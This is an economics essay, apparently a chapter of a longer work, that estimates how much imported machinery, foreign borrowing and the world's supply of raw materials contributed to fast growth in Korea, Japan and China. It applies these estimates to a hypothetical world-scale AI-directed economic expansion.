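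The formula is of no use for estimating the effects of a complete cut-off. It predicts no new capital when Z is zero, but largely closed economies have built a great deal of capital.

Lee tested the main prediction on 89 countries between 1960 and 1985. Countries that used relatively more imported machinery grew faster, after allowing for initial income, schooling, population growth and the investment rate. A machinery ratio 0.1 higher was associated with income per person growing 0.3 percentage points faster a year. Total imports as a share of GDP had no significant effect after controlling for the machinery ratio, so the result does not simply reflect openness to trade.

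If a quarter of investment is imported, the ratio of imported to domestically made capital goods is one-third. Lee's estimate then implies that doing without the imports would lower growth by about 1 percentage point a year. This is similar to the 0.7-point loss in the sample economy, but the two losses should have different causes. Lee holds the real investment rate constant, so the estimate excludes the loss from buying less capital when machines are expensive. The 1-point loss would have to come from imported machines being more productive. Taken literally, the two losses add up to 1.7 points.

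There are good reasons not to take the estimate literally. A country that is booming for other reasons will order more foreign machines, and a government that runs its economy well may attract both growth and imports. Lee tried to address this with instrumental variables, using only the part of the import ratio that could be predicted from supposedly independent factors, namely land area, distance from trading partners and tariffs. The estimate more than doubled, to 0.7 points of growth for each 0.1 in the ratio. But distance and tariffs can affect growth in many other ways, for example by keeping out foreign competition or ideas. The new estimate is also imprecise. For the sample economy, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.7 points to a loss of 4.

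Countries that imported relatively more machinery grew faster among the 68 outside the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, but more slowly among its 21 members. The OECD sample is too small to prove that such imports do harm, but the result fits Lee's argument that the benefit comes from buying from richer countries.

Eaton and Kortum (2001), in *Trade in capital goods*, studied productivity levels instead of growth rates. They observed that a few advanced countries do most of the world's innovation and export most of its capital goods. They fitted a model to data on equipment production and trade between pairs of countries to estimate trade barriers and each country's equipment prices. Differences in the relative price of equipment explained about 25 percent of the differences in productivity between countries, and trade barriers accounted for about half of that.

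If one country is ten times as productive as another, an eighth of that gap, measured in logarithms, is a factor of about 1.3. A poor country that removed its barriers over 30 years would therefore gain about 1 percent a year. This estimate relies on equipment prices that Eaton and Kortum derived from their model, which is its weak point. The recorded prices for 1985 showed no systematic difference between rich and poor countries. Eaton and Kortum set them aside because they thought the records missed differences in quality and some of the costs of installing equipment in poor countries.

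These estimates suggest that a poor economy that could no longer import machinery would lose about 1 percentage point of growth a year, and perhaps 2. None of them justifies a precise figure.

### When foreign exchange runs out

The calculations so far assume that a country can make a substitute, at a price, for any machine it cannot import. The economists Hollis Chenery and Alan Strout assumed the opposite in a 1966 article on foreign aid. In their two-gap model, each unit of investment needs a fixed amount of imported equipment. Investment then has two limits:

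I ≤ S + F and m × I + N ≤ X + F.

A country's investment faces two limits. Under the first, the saving gap, investment cannot exceed domestic saving (S) plus the inflow of foreign loans and aid (F). Under the second, the foreign-exchange gap, export earnings (X) plus F must cover the imported machinery that investment requires (m per unit of investment) and the cost of other essential imports such as oil (N). The tighter limit determines how much the country can invest.

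Suppose the sample economy saves 35, receives no foreign funds, exports 15 and needs 10 of other imports. That leaves 5 for foreign machinery. If a quarter of every investment project has to be imported, the economy can invest only 20. The remaining 15 of saving cannot become capital, because a factory building can't produce anything without its machines. Capital growth drops from 9 to 3 percent and output growth from 8 to 5.6. An extra dollar of exports or aid would allow four dollars of investment, whereas a dollar of aid allows only one when saving is the limit.

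Shortages of foreign exchange repeatedly held back both Japan and Korea. According to Japan's Ministry of Finance, rising exports set off a boom in 1956 that led to overheating and a worse balance of payments in 1957, and the pattern continued through the late 1950s. Cohen's *Japan's Postwar Economy* quotes an official finding that industrial production had doubled in six years while the use of imported raw materials rose 134 percent. *Getting interventions right* (Rodrik 1995) reports that a shortage of foreign exchange led Korea's government to cut the list of permitted imports from between 1,000 and 1,600 items in 1961–63 to fewer than 500 in late 1964.

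Rodrik treats the foreign-exchange limit as central to Korea's growth. Korea was bad at making capital goods, so when investment rose sharply in the 1960s, imports had to rise with it, and exports had to rise to pay for them. Capital goods account for most of the increase in imports relative to GDP. Exports went from under 5 percent of GDP around 1960 to over 30 percent by the early 1980s. In Rodrik's account, exports allowed the boom to continue but did not cause it.

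The same history shows the limit of the two-gap model. A country may be unable to export more or build its own machines for a few years, but over a decade it can move workers into export industries, devalue its currency to make exporting profitable, and learn to make the simpler equipment. Japan kept growing fast until 1973 despite its payments crises. The 2.4-point loss in the example is therefore a better guide to a few bad years than to a whole catch-up period.

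### What a world-scale expansion would lose

*Capital Goods Trade and Economic Development* (Mutreja, Ravikumar and Sposi, 2014) reports that ten countries make almost 80 percent of the world's capital goods and that poor countries import most of theirs. An AI-directed expansion at world scale would include all ten. It would not need ten years to learn to make an excavator, and it would not have to pay twice the world price for looms, because it would include the firms that set that price. The 0.7-point loss applies to a poor country cut off from the world, not to the world as a whole.

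The know-how is inside as well. Factories in poor regions could still copy the best ones, but the best would depend on new invention.

The world as a whole cannot, as Korea did, buy more machines than its own builders can make. Korea's imports of machine tools grew 46 percent a year between 1971 and 1978, and foreign builders could fill those orders because Korea was a small customer. If the whole world wanted 46 percent more machine tools every year, the builders would have to expand at that pace too, using machine tools that their customers also wanted.

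Individual machine builders have grown that fast. Japan's largest producer of machining centres made 44 in 1975 and 900 in 1982, an increase of 54 percent a year. But machining centres were replacing older machines. In Britain, spending on machining centres more than doubled between 1978 and 1982, while total spending on machine tools that do milling rose only 11 percent, before allowing for inflation. A new product can grow quickly by taking workers, castings and customers from an old one, but the machine-building industry as a whole cannot grow that way.

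If orders exceeded capacity, machine prices would rise, and the formula used for the sample economy would apply again, though with a different meaning. If machinery made up half of investment and its price rose 50 percent, output growth would be 0.9 percentage points lower for as long as the shortage lasted.

Although the world as a whole cannot run short of foreign exchange, it can run short of a component that every project needs. The two-gap arithmetic then applies with that component's output in place of export earnings. If hydraulic valves were scarce, Daewoo could still get more by outbidding another customer, but increasing the supply to all excavator makers would require more valve factories and the machines and skilled workers to run them.

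## What foreign borrowing and investment contributed

A country can invest more than it saves only if foreigners lend it the difference, give it or accept assets in exchange. Economists call this net inflow foreign saving, because foreigners supply goods that they could have consumed themselves. It equals the deficit on the current account, the record of a country's trade, interest, dividends and gifts with the rest of the world. Investment is therefore the sum of domestic saving and foreign saving:

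I = S + F.

In 1982, Korea invested 26.2 percent of its national output, saved 21.5 percent and received 4.8 percent from abroad, according to Labs (1997), *The Role of Foreign Aid in Development*, a memorandum for the US Congressional Budget Office. Saving and foreign funds don't add up exactly to investment because of rounding.

The equation is true by definition, so it cannot show what would have happened without the inflow. If nobody had lent to Korea, Koreans might have invested less, or consumed less and saved more.

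### How much each country relied on foreign saving

Korea relied heavily on foreign capital at first. The table uses Labs's annual figures up to 1974 and figures from Collins and Park (1989), in *Savings and Investment*, for later years. The later figures exclude grants, but foreign aid to Korea had almost ended by then.

| Period | Korean investment as a share of output | Share of investment paid for by grants | Share paid for by borrowing | Total foreign share |
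|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–62 | 12% | 72% | −2% | 70% |
| 1963–66 | 17% | 37% | 10% | 47% |
| 1967–71 | 26% | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| 1972–74 | 26% | 6% | 24% | 30% |
| 1975–79 | 30% | – | 12% | 12% |
| 1980–84 | 29% | – | 16% | 16% |

The foreign share was highest before the boom began, when most of the money was American aid. Labs describes how Syngman Rhee's government tried to maximise the gap that aid would fill, even telling ministries to understate the harvest. After 1962, loans gradually replaced grants, and domestic saving rose from 14 percent of output in 1965 to 29 percent in 1978. Korea borrowed most heavily in 1974 and 1980, after the two oil price shocks, when the current-account deficit reached 11 and 9 percent of output.

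Taiwan also started with American aid, which covered about 80 percent of its trade deficit until 1963–64 and paid for about 36 percent of its imports, according to Taiwan Today. Imports were only a little over a tenth of output in the 1950s, so aid was worth roughly 4 percent of output. When the aid ended in 1965, the government expected to rely on domestic savings and ordinary credit. *The Process of Industrialization in Taiwan* argues that saving by farmers had mattered more than aid all along.

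Japan financed nearly all of its own investment. *Foreign Capital in Economic Development* points out that it had not used much foreign money in its earlier industrialisation either. During its period of fast growth, its current account moved between small deficits and small surpluses. The payments crises of the 1950s show how little it could borrow, because with easy credit it could have covered its deficits without cutting its boom short.

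China, the largest of the fast-growing economies, was a net lender. It saved more than it invested, running a current-account surplus over 1970–2004 as a whole and also over 1985–97 and 2000–04, according to *Foreign Capital and Economic Growth* (Prasad, Rajan and Subramanian, 2007).

### Direct investment

China nevertheless received a great deal of foreign direct investment, in which a foreign firm sets up or buys a business and runs it. According to Bosworth and Collins (1999), in *Capital Flows to Developing Economies*, China was the largest recipient in the developing world in the 1990s, but it took few foreign loans and sold few shares or bonds to foreigners.

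A country can receive direct investment and still be a net lender. Suppose a foreign company brings $100 million to China to build a factory, and the Chinese central bank buys those dollars and lends them to the United States government. China has a new factory but has used no foreign saving on net, because the concrete and labour came out of its own output. It has in effect exchanged a safe foreign asset for a factory that comes with foreign designs, managers and customers.

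Bosworth and Collins found a similar pattern in 58 developing countries between 1978 and 1995. Each extra dollar of foreign direct investment raised total investment by about a dollar. But domestic saving rose too, so the current account did not worsen. Loans raised investment by less, and purchases of shares and bonds raised it least.

Direct investment therefore probably benefited China mainly by bringing know-how and access to export markets. But foreign ownership does not guarantee better methods. Fernald and Neiman found that technology worsened among Singapore's favoured firms, many of which were foreign.

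### Removing foreign saving from the sample economy

Suppose the sample economy invests 35, of which 30 comes from its own saving and 5 from abroad. If the inflow stops and domestic saving doesn't change, investment falls to 30. Wear still takes 12.5, so the capital stock of 250 grows by 17.5, or 7 percent instead of 9. With a capital share of 0.4, output growth falls by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 percentage points, from 8 to 7.2 percent.

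This loss shrinks over time, as the loss from more expensive machinery did. After ten years the loss is slightly under 0.4 points, and output eventually settles about 10 percent below the path it would have followed with the inflow.

The initial loss is smaller if people respond by saving more:

| Share of the lost inflow replaced by extra domestic saving | Investment | Capital growth | Output growth |
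|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| A quarter | 31.25 | 7.5% | 7.4% |
| Half | 32.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| All | 35 | 9.0% | 8.0% |

Bosworth and Collins provide some evidence on the likely response. To separate cause from effect, they looked mainly at changes in inflows caused by changes in the worldwide supply of capital. An extra dollar of inflow raised investment by 52 cents and the current-account deficit by 69 cents, and the other 31 cents went into reserves and other foreign assets. So about three-quarters of the foreign saving a country used went into investment, and the rest into consumption. If the process works the same way in reverse, the second row of the table applies, and output growth falls by 0.6 points. But among the 18 emerging-market economies in the sample, the effect on saving was smaller and not statistically significant, so the data for those countries are also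 consistent with no response.

The response may be weaker in very poor countries, where people have little consumption to give up. An article in the IMF's magazine Finance & Development (2001) reported that each extra dollar of inflows to Africa raised investment by more than a dollar. It also found that a dollar of foreign capital adds less to investment as a country becomes more integrated with the world economy. Korea was probably closer to the African case in 1960 than in 1980.

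Collins and Park (1989) give a much larger estimate for Korea in *Korea's Rapid Growth*. They credit foreign saving with 3.3 percentage points of the country's 8.2 percent annual growth between 1962 and 1982, and with 4.8 points of 9.7 percent in 1967–71. Their method credits foreign saving with the same share of growth as the share of investment it financed. This assumes that each unit of investment would have added as much output if total investment had been lower, and they call the results "indicative only".

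Collins and Park's estimate of investment's contribution also includes growth that came from new workers and better production methods, so growth accounting gives a smaller figure. Foreign saving was about 10 percent of Korean output in 1967–71. If capital was worth 2.5 years of output, the inflow added 4 percentage points to capital growth and, with Young's capital share of 0.32, 1.3 points to output growth. If capital was worth only 1.5 years of output, the inflow added 2.1 points to output growth. That is a substantial contribution, but less than half of what Collins and Park estimated.

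### Why the measured gains are small

The borrower keeps only part of the extra output that foreign capital produces. In the sample economy, 5 units of borrowed capital produce 0.8 units of output a year. Replacing worn-out equipment takes 0.25, and interest at 6 percent takes 0.3. The country keeps the remaining 0.25.

Domestic saving would also have financed much of the same capital later. In *The Elusive Gains from International Financial Integration*, Gourinchas and Jeanne (2006) used a growth model to compare a typical developing country that cannot borrow or lend abroad with one that can do so freely. They found that opening up was worth about as much as a permanent 1 percent rise in consumption, far less than the kind of productivity take-off that some developing countries have achieved.

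Estimates of the gain from foreign borrowing and investment depend on the model. *Financial Integration, Growth, and Volatility*, an IMF working paper, estimates an average gain of about 10 percent for 32 countries. Its model includes direct investment and allows financial integration to affect long-run growth. The paper describes its estimates as an upper bound.

### The allocation puzzle

Standard theory predicts that fast-growing countries should borrow the most from abroad. Rising productivity makes new factories more profitable, and people who expect to be richer can borrow against their future income. *Capital Flows to Developing Countries* (Gourinchas and Jeanne, 2007) tested this on 69 developing countries between 1980 and 2000. It used each country's actual productivity growth and investment to calculate how much foreign capital the country should have received according to the theory.

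In practice, countries with faster productivity growth tended to receive less foreign capital. Korea received almost no net inflow, though its productivity grew 4.5 percent a year. Madagascar received inflows worth 6 percent of output, though its productivity fell 1.1 percent a year. To finance the investment that its productivity growth called for, the average Asian country should have received inflows worth 81 percent of its initial output over the period, but it received only 12.5 percent. African countries should have exported capital but received inflows worth more than 40 percent of their initial output. Gourinchas and Jeanne called this the allocation puzzle.

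Prasad and colleagues found a similar pattern in growth rates. Among 56 developing countries between 1970 and 2004, those with a current-account balance higher by 1 percent of GDP grew about 0.1 percentage points faster. Among countries that invested a lot, those that relied less on foreign capital grew about 1 percentage point faster. They suggested that weak banks could not direct foreign money to good projects, and that inflows raised the value of the currency, which made manufactured exports less competitive.

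Several economists disputed this reading in the discussion published with the paper. Benjamin Friedman pointed out that causation could run from growth to capital flows. If growth speeds up for some other reason, people may save more, and a country with a given investment rate then needs less foreign money. Peter Henry argued that policies that encourage saving and keep the exchange rate competitive tend to produce both growth and surpluses, even if foreign capital does no harm. The results partly support these objections, because the link between surpluses and growth disappears once the regression includes domestic saving.

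Other explanations concern what savers do with their money. Benhima (2013), in *A Reappraisal of the Allocation Puzzle through the Portfolio Approach*, attributes the allocation puzzle to investment risks that people in developing countries cannot insure against. A Bank of Canada paper also titled *Capital Flows to Developing Countries* emphasises scarce consumer credit. In its model, people in fast-growing countries buy safe assets abroad, so money flows out on balance even while direct investment flows in. The statistical pattern may not be robust, since Alfaro, Kalemli-Ozcan and Volosovych show that correlations of this kind can be positive or negative.

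Korea's history is another reason for caution. Gourinchas and Jeanne's sample begins in 1980, after Korea had grown fast for nearly two decades with heavy foreign financing. A sample that began in 1960 would include years in which foreigners financed 40 percent or more of Korean investment. Raghuram Rajan, who co-wrote the growth study, acknowledged that faster-growing developing countries tended to have larger deficits in the 1970s.

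Even so, aid alone did not produce Korea's boom, because aid was highest relative to investment before the boom started. Labs concludes that the reforms of the 1960s and an educated workforce would probably have brought significant but slower growth anyway. American aid had also paid for railways, ports and power systems that later industries used.

The allocation puzzle is therefore weak evidence that foreign capital harms growth, but Japan and China are strong evidence that a country can grow at 9 or 10 percent a year without a net capital inflow.

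### Counting the same dollar twice

A foreign loan appears twice in a country's accounts, as an addition to the saving available for investment and as payment for imports. Labs reports that in the 1950s American economic aid was equivalent to 77 percent of all saving in Korea and 69 percent of its imports. These were largely the same dollars, so adding the two contributions would greatly overstate what the aid provided.

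In 1975 Korea invested 30 percent of its output, and foreigners supplied 9 of those 30 percentage points through foreign saving. Each unit of investment needed 0.48 units of imports, according to Collins and Park, so fixed investment used imports worth about 12 percent of output. Adding this 12 percent to foreign saving would wrongly put the foreign contribution at 21 percent of output, because Korea paid for the imports that foreign saving didn't cover by exporting.

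In the sample economy, it would be double counting to subtract 5 from investment for the lost loan and another 5 for the machines it would have paid for. That error would make output growth appear to fall by 1.6 points instead of 0.8.

Having to build expensive machines at home adds to the loss from losing the loan. If the economy loses both the loan and access to foreign machines, it has 30 to invest. A quarter of that, 7.5, now buys only half as much machinery. Real investment is therefore 26.25, capital grows 5.5 percent and output growth falls by 1.4 points. This is slightly less than the sum of the two separate losses, 0.8 and 0.7, because an economy that invests less also needs fewer machines.

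A country short of foreign exchange can lose more than this, because a shortage of one dollar may hold up a project worth several dollars. In that case, the foreign-exchange calculation should replace the saving calculation rather than be added to it.

### What the world as a whole can do

For the world as a whole, net foreign borrowing (F) is zero, so investment can rise only if saving does. One region can still borrow from another, which may put the world's saving to better use but does not add to it.

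A small country can borrow abroad to finance a boom without raising the interest rate it pays. If the whole world tries to invest more, interest rates rise until people save more or firms give up some projects. Gourinchas and Jeanne make the same point about a closed economy, where faster productivity growth increases investment only if higher interest rates lead people to save more.

The sample economy borrows 5 from abroad, consumes 70 and invests 35. To invest as much without borrowing, it would have to cut consumption to 65, or by about 7 percent. To replace all foreign saving in 1967–71, Korea would have had to cut consumption by about 12 percent, a severe sacrifice for a poor population. A richer world could bear such a cut more easily, and the cut would be smaller if output rose at the same time. While it was small, an AI-directed sector could borrow from the human economy, but at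 world scale its investment would have to come from output that nobody consumed.

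## What happened when China outgrew the world's supply of raw materials

A small economy can import ore, coal and oil without raising their price. China lost that advantage after 2000, when its growth in an ordinary year began to need more extra material than the world's mines could readily supply. Its steel output grew about 23 percent in 2004, or 50 million tonnes. In 2011 it grew only 9 percent, but that was 58 million tonnes, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Reflections on China and Mining Investment in Australia*.

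### China's share of the world's materials

The table combines figures from three sources. *China's emergence in global commodity markets* (Coates and Luu) covers coal, copper and iron ore up to 2010. *Assessing the Competitiveness of the Supply Side Response to China's Iron Ore Demand Shock* (Hurst, 2015) gives steel output. The last column comes from the World Economic Forum's *China's staggering demand for commodities* (2018).

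| Material | China's share of the world total around 2000 | 2010–12 | 2016–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 15% | 46% | 50% |
| Iron ore | under 26% | 52% | – |
| Coal | 29% | almost 50% | 50% |
| Copper | about 13% | about 40% | 50% |
| Cement | 42% (2003) | – | 59% |

The early copper figure is inferred by assuming that use outside China stayed flat. Chinese copper use grew about 16 percent a year in the decade to 2010, more than quadrupling, so a 40 percent share in 2010 implies about 13 percent in 2000. The two earlier steel figures and the 2003 cement figure are shares of output, and the rest are shares of consumption.

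China's share of the growth in demand was even larger. China accounted for 84 percent of the increase in world steel output between 2000 and 2012. According to bank research quoted in the World Economic Forum's *What is China's share of global commodity consumption?* (2015), it also accounted for 50 to 100 percent of the ten-year increase in consumption in most major commodity markets.

In 2011 China produced about 15 percent of world output at internationally comparable prices and used around three times as much metal per unit of output as the world average, mainly because it invested nearly half of its GDP. *China's Evolving Demand for Commodities* (Roberts, Saunders and colleagues, 2016) reports that more than half of China's steel went into construction. An AI-directed buildout would consist mostly of investment, so its share of world demand for materials would probably exceed its share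 of world output too.

### Iron ore from surplus to shortage and back

Japan's earlier catch-up boom had left the iron ore market with spare capacity. Its ore imports rose from 39 million tonnes in 1965 to 132 million in 1975 and then stopped growing. Japanese steelmakers had signed long-term contracts for more ore than they needed, and they invoked escape clauses on about 37 percent of their contracted Brazilian imports and 18 percent of their Australian ones, which freed that ore for other buyers. World ore exports grew only 1.5 percent a year in the 1980s and 2 percent in the 1990s, and mining companies cut costs instead of opening mines.

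When Chinese demand began rising rapidly around 2000, miners filled the first orders from the surplus ore. The price was still only $13.83 a tonne in 2003, so they had little reason to expand at the time when they needed to start.

China's ore imports then rose from 148 million tonnes in 2003 to 745 million in 2012, or 20 percent a year. The increase was more than six times Japan's between 1965 and 1975. The price reached 187 dollars a tonne in 2011. Adding Hurst's figures for large and small exporters, world exports grew from 591 million tonnes in 2003 to 1,010 million in 2009, or about 9 percent a year. That was more than four times as fast as in the 1990s but less than half as fast as China's imports.

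China's iron ore imports could grow faster than the world market only while China's share of that market was modest. In 2003 China bought a quarter of the world's exported ore. By 2012 it accounted for 64 percent of world imports, according to Dry Cargo International's *Iron ore trades shipping markets greatly affected by China's iron ore requirements*, and all other countries together imported slightly less than they had in 2003.

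The shortage also broke the industry's way of setting prices. Until the mid-2000s, miners and steelmakers negotiated one price a year, and the first pair to agree usually set it for the rest. In 2008 the Brazilian miner Vale settled with Japanese and Korean mills on a 65 percent rise. The Anglo-Australian miner Rio Tinto held out and got rises of 80 percent for fine ore and 97 percent for lump ore from the Chinese steelmaker Baosteel.

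The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Iron Ore Pricing* (2012) explains why the industry abandoned annual contracts. In 2007 the spot price, the price for immediate delivery, rose far above the contract price, so miners sold extra ore on the spot market. In mid-2008 the spot price fell below the contract price, and buyers cut their contract purchases to the minimum. The industry moved to quarterly and then monthly contracts, and by 2012 monthly contracts and spot sales covered more than half of Australian exports. Prices then responded to demand much faster. In the first months of 2010 the spot price rose by nearly 70 percent, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Boom in the Prices of Steel-making Commodities* (2010). Caputo, Robinson and Wang (2013) found that the spot price of ore tends to overshoot after an unexpected change in Chinese steel prices.

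Chinese steel officials blamed the three largest miners, Rio Tinto, BHP Billiton and Vale, for holding back ore and fixing prices. If they were right, the episode would show the power of a cartel more than the difficulty of opening mines. Hurst found little evidence for the charge. Between 2003 and 2009, smaller producers raised their exports 14 percent a year, which a cartel would have tried to prevent. The big three managed only 6.6 percent, which could reflect either deliberate restraint or slow construction. But from 2010 to 2012 their exports grew 8.8 percent a year while those of smaller producers almost stopped growing, so any restraint did not last.

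Investment in new mines was very large for the supplying countries. Australian mining investment rose from an average of about 2 percent of GDP before the boom to just under 8 percent in 2012, according to Kent's *After the boom* (2016), although much of the later spending went into natural gas. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Iron Ore, Coal and Gas Sectors* (2011) reports that Rio Tinto was raising its iron ore capacity from 220 to 283 million tonnes a year by 2013, and that Fortescue, a newer company, was going from 55 to 155 million. Australia's committed iron ore projects cost about 35 billion Australian dollars in total and would raise the country's output by about half within four years. Brazil's main problem was its distance from China, so in 2008 Vale ordered a fleet of giant ore carriers, due between 2011 and 2013, to save 4 to 5 dollars a tonne on the voyage.

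Kent gives three reasons why the new ore came late. Nobody had foreseen the size of the boom, few expected it to last, and large projects take years to plan, approve and build. Expanding an existing Australian mine with its own railway and port took perhaps two to four years from the decision. Gas plants took three to five. A new mining region could take far longer. Rio Tinto had held permits for the Simandou deposit in Guinea since 1997 and still had no mine there in 2008, when the government took half of the deposit away, citing the delay. (Hurst suspects that bribery was the real reason.)

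Roberts and colleagues date the first clear easing of commodity prices to 2011. GlobalCapital's *Australia's miners and the iron wall of supply* reported that late that year the bank UBS still estimated demand for seaborne iron ore at 1.09 billion tonnes and supply at 1 billion, with a surplus expected only by 2015. The surplus arrived in the middle of 2014, when the four largest exporters added about 160 million tonnes over the year. Around a decade had passed between the end of the old surplus and the start of the new one.

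Demand for iron ore weakened as the new mines opened. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *China's Steel and Iron Ore Sector* (2012) reports that the Chinese government had withdrawn its stimulus spending and restricted property purchases, and that steel mills able to make 850 million tonnes a year produced 680 million in 2011. Ore fell to 129 dollars a tonne in 2012. Some Chinese mines, which work poor ore at high cost, cut output to about 60 percent of capacity, while imports kept growing. In November 2015, ore for January delivery fell below 40 dollars a tonne when the new Roy Hill mine in Australia was about to start shipping (Mining Weekly, *Iron-ore futures fall below $40/t as new Australian supply arises*).

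The iron ore price never returned to its 2003 level. It averaged 102 dollars in 2025, according to SMM's *Can the Iron Ore Price Dam Hold Under Heavy Supply Pressure?* (2026). China now buys about three-quarters of all seaborne ore, and its state-backed buying company is pressing miners to change how they set prices, according to Mining Weekly's *Australia flags risk to iron ore price from China state buyer* (2026). A very large buyer raises prices when it orders more, but it may also be able to negotiate them down.

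### Copper and oil

China had the same difficulty with copper. It imports about two-thirds of the copper ore it needs, and in 2010 it also bought refined copper equal to 40 percent of world trade in the metal. When steel and iron ore prices dropped in 2012, copper prices did not immediately follow. Most other commodity prices were fairly stable, and China's share of world copper use kept rising, reaching half by 2017.

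Oil is a case where supply did not respond to rising demand at all. World output grew 10 percent over 2006 and 2007, and Chinese oil consumption rose by 870,000 barrels a day, but oil production stagnated between 2005 and 2007, according to Econbrowser's *Causes of the Oil Shock of 2007-08*. Unless somebody was drawing down stocks, each extra barrel that China used was one that people elsewhere gave up, and the price had to rise until they did. A country can obtain more oil by outbidding other buyers in this way, which the world as a whole can't do.

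### Did China cause the price rise?

Prices of many materials rose together, which suggests a common cause, but researchers disagree about how much of the rise Chinese growth caused. In *Super-Cycles of Commodity Prices Since the Mid-Nineteenth Century*, Erten and Ocampo identify four price cycles between 1865 and 2009, each lasting 30 to 40 years, with prices moving 20 to 40 percent above or below their trend. They conclude that demand drives the cycles in non-oil prices, because those prices follow world GDP, but they find that oil prices affect GDP instead.

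Jacks and Stuermer (2018), in *What Drives Commodity Price Booms and Busts?*, studied 15 commodities, including copper and steel but not iron ore or oil, from 1870 to 2015. They separated three kinds of surprise:

- changes in world demand for all commodities, which explain 31 percent of price movements on average
- disruptions to the supply of one commodity, which explain 20 percent
- a remainder, mostly stockpiling and changes in demand for one commodity, which explains 49 percent

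They attribute the series of unexpected increases in demand from the late 1990s to China's industrialisation and urbanisation. The 31 percent is an average over almost a century and a half, so it does not measure China's part in this boom. It may also understate the effect of growth like China's, because the remainder includes unexpected changes in how much material the world uses per unit of GDP. A shift of world growth towards a country that builds as heavily as China is one such change.

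In *Did Unexpectedly Strong Economic Growth Cause the Oil Price Shock of 2003-2008?*, Lutz Kilian and Bruce Hicks used a more direct measure for oil, revisions to professional forecasts of GDP growth. An upward revision shows that growth surprised the forecasters. Most of the surprises came from emerging economies. The oil price rose after each one, peaking 12 to 16 months later, and together the surprises predict much of the price rise from 2003 to 2008 and of the fall that followed.

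This contradicts Erten and Ocampo's finding for oil, though perhaps only in part. They looked for regularities over more than a century, a period that included wars and embargoes that cut supply and damaged growth. Kilian and Hicks explained five years in which no such disruption dominated. In *Causes and Consequences of the Oil Shock of 2007-08*, James Hamilton takes a position between the two. He agrees that demand was strong but gives equal weight to stagnant production, and he argues that the high price did harm. He thinks that without its effect on consumer spending and car sales, the first year of the American downturn that began in late 2007 would probably not have counted as a recession.

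None of these studies gives a single figure for China's share of the price rise. *Chinese supercycle can't be repeated* cites a World Bank estimate that a drop of one percentage point in Chinese growth could lower average commodity prices by about 6 percent after two years, and other estimates for metals of 1.3 to 5.5 percent. Even the largest of these effects is small compared with the thirteenfold rise in the price of iron ore. The rest of that rise came from an unusually low starting price and from mines that could not expand in time.

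### What the shortage cost China

The ore bill is the tonnage imported multiplied by the price. Dividing it by GDP at market exchange rates shows how heavy it was.

| | 2003 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron ore imports, million tonnes | 148 | 686 | 745 |
| Price per tonne | $13.83 | $187.18 (peak) | $128.87 |
| Ore bill | $2 billion | $128 billion | $96 billion |
| China's GDP | $1.66 trillion | $7.55 trillion | $8.53 trillion |
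| Bill as a share of GDP | 0.1% | 1.7% | 1.1% |

The 2011 bill is an upper bound, because it prices every tonne at that year's peak. The 2003 bill is probably too low, because the contract price excluded shipping, but even at three times that price the ore would have cost less than 0.4 percent of GDP. The bill therefore rose by about 1 percent of GDP in nine years. In that time, China's output grew by about 10 percent a year according to official figures, reaching 2.4 times its starting level.

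Iron ore made up 13.7 percent of China's spending on imported commodities in 2014, according to Roberts and colleagues. If the share was similar in 2012, the whole commodity bill was about 700 billion dollars, or 8 percent of GDP. If all these prices had tripled, as average commodity prices did in real terms between 1998 and 2008, higher prices would account for two-thirds of the bill, or 5.5 percent of GDP. Spread over nine years, that would have reduced income growth by 0.6 percentage points a year. This estimate is on the high side, because it attributes the whole recovery from the very low prices of the 1990s to the shortage.

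This reduces purchasing power, not real GDP, but it can slow later growth if people respond by investing less. In the sample economy, a loss of 1 percent of output, taken entirely from investment, lowers capital growth from 9 to 8.6 percent and output growth by less than 0.2 percentage points. A loss of 5.5 percent lowers output growth by 0.9 points for as long as prices stay that high.

China seems to have avoided even this. As a net lender, it could pay more for ore without cancelling projects. Foreigners also bore some of the cost, because roughly a tenth of the metal products supplied in China were exported inside machines and appliances. The timing is also evidence against a large effect on growth. China grew fastest while prices were rising and slowed as they fell, as one would expect if growth was moving prices. Cheaper materials might have made China grow even faster, but by less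 than a percentage point a year on these figures.

Most of the money went to the mining countries. Australia's terms of trade rose 85 percent between the early 2000s and late 2011. According to Kent, Australians gained through wages, taxes and profits, and through cheaper imports once the currency had risen, while foreign owners of the mines kept a share. In 2014 the four biggest low-cost exporters could deliver ore to China for between 47 and 71 dollars a tonne, excluding the cost of building the mines. At the 2012 price of 129 dollars a tonne, those costs would have left at least 58 dollars a tonne to repay investors and enrich owners and governments.

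Some of the cost was a real waste of resources. High prices led Chinese firms to expand mines that were worth running only during the shortage, and the mines' workers and equipment were partly idle afterwards.

### What carries over to a world-scale expansion

If the whole world is expanding, the transfer to mining countries is not a loss, because the mine owners belong to the expanding economy and a high ore price moves income from one part of it to another. Growth may even be faster if the owners invest more of that income than the steelmakers would have. Jacks and Stuermer use similar reasoning when they assume that supply disruptions and stockpiling have no lasting effect on world GDP. Because they assume this, their results aren't evidence that a shortage is harmless to the world.

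The capital that new mines require does carry over. Australia's 35 billion dollars of committed projects would add roughly 200 million tonnes a year, at about 175 dollars per tonne of annual capacity. At that rate, the 600 million tonne increase in China's imports required about 105 billion dollars of new mines, railways and ports, which is little more than China paid for ore in 2012 alone. The Australian and American dollars were worth about the same at the time. The estimate excludes ships and the cost overruns on many projects.

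Foreign companies mostly financed, equipped and ran the new mines, so China did not have to supply this capital itself. Australia drew workers and investment away from its other export industries to build them. The resource sector and the activity supporting it grew from about 10 to 18 percent of Australia's GDP. A world-scale expansion would have no outside economy to draw on, so it would have to divert the excavators, steel and engineers from its other investments.

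The sample economy gives a rough estimate of this burden. At 175 dollars a tonne, the mines that supplied China's imported ore in 2012 were worth about 1.5 percent of its GDP. If its other imported commodities needed as much capital per dollar of sales, all the foreign mines and wells that supplied China were worth about 11 percent of GDP. Adding 11 to the sample economy's capital of 250, with no change in output or investment, lowers capital growth from 9 to 8.4 percent and output growth by about 0.2 percentage points. The true loss might be smaller, because a closed economy doesn't have to make exports to pay for its materials, or larger if it has to mine poorer ores.

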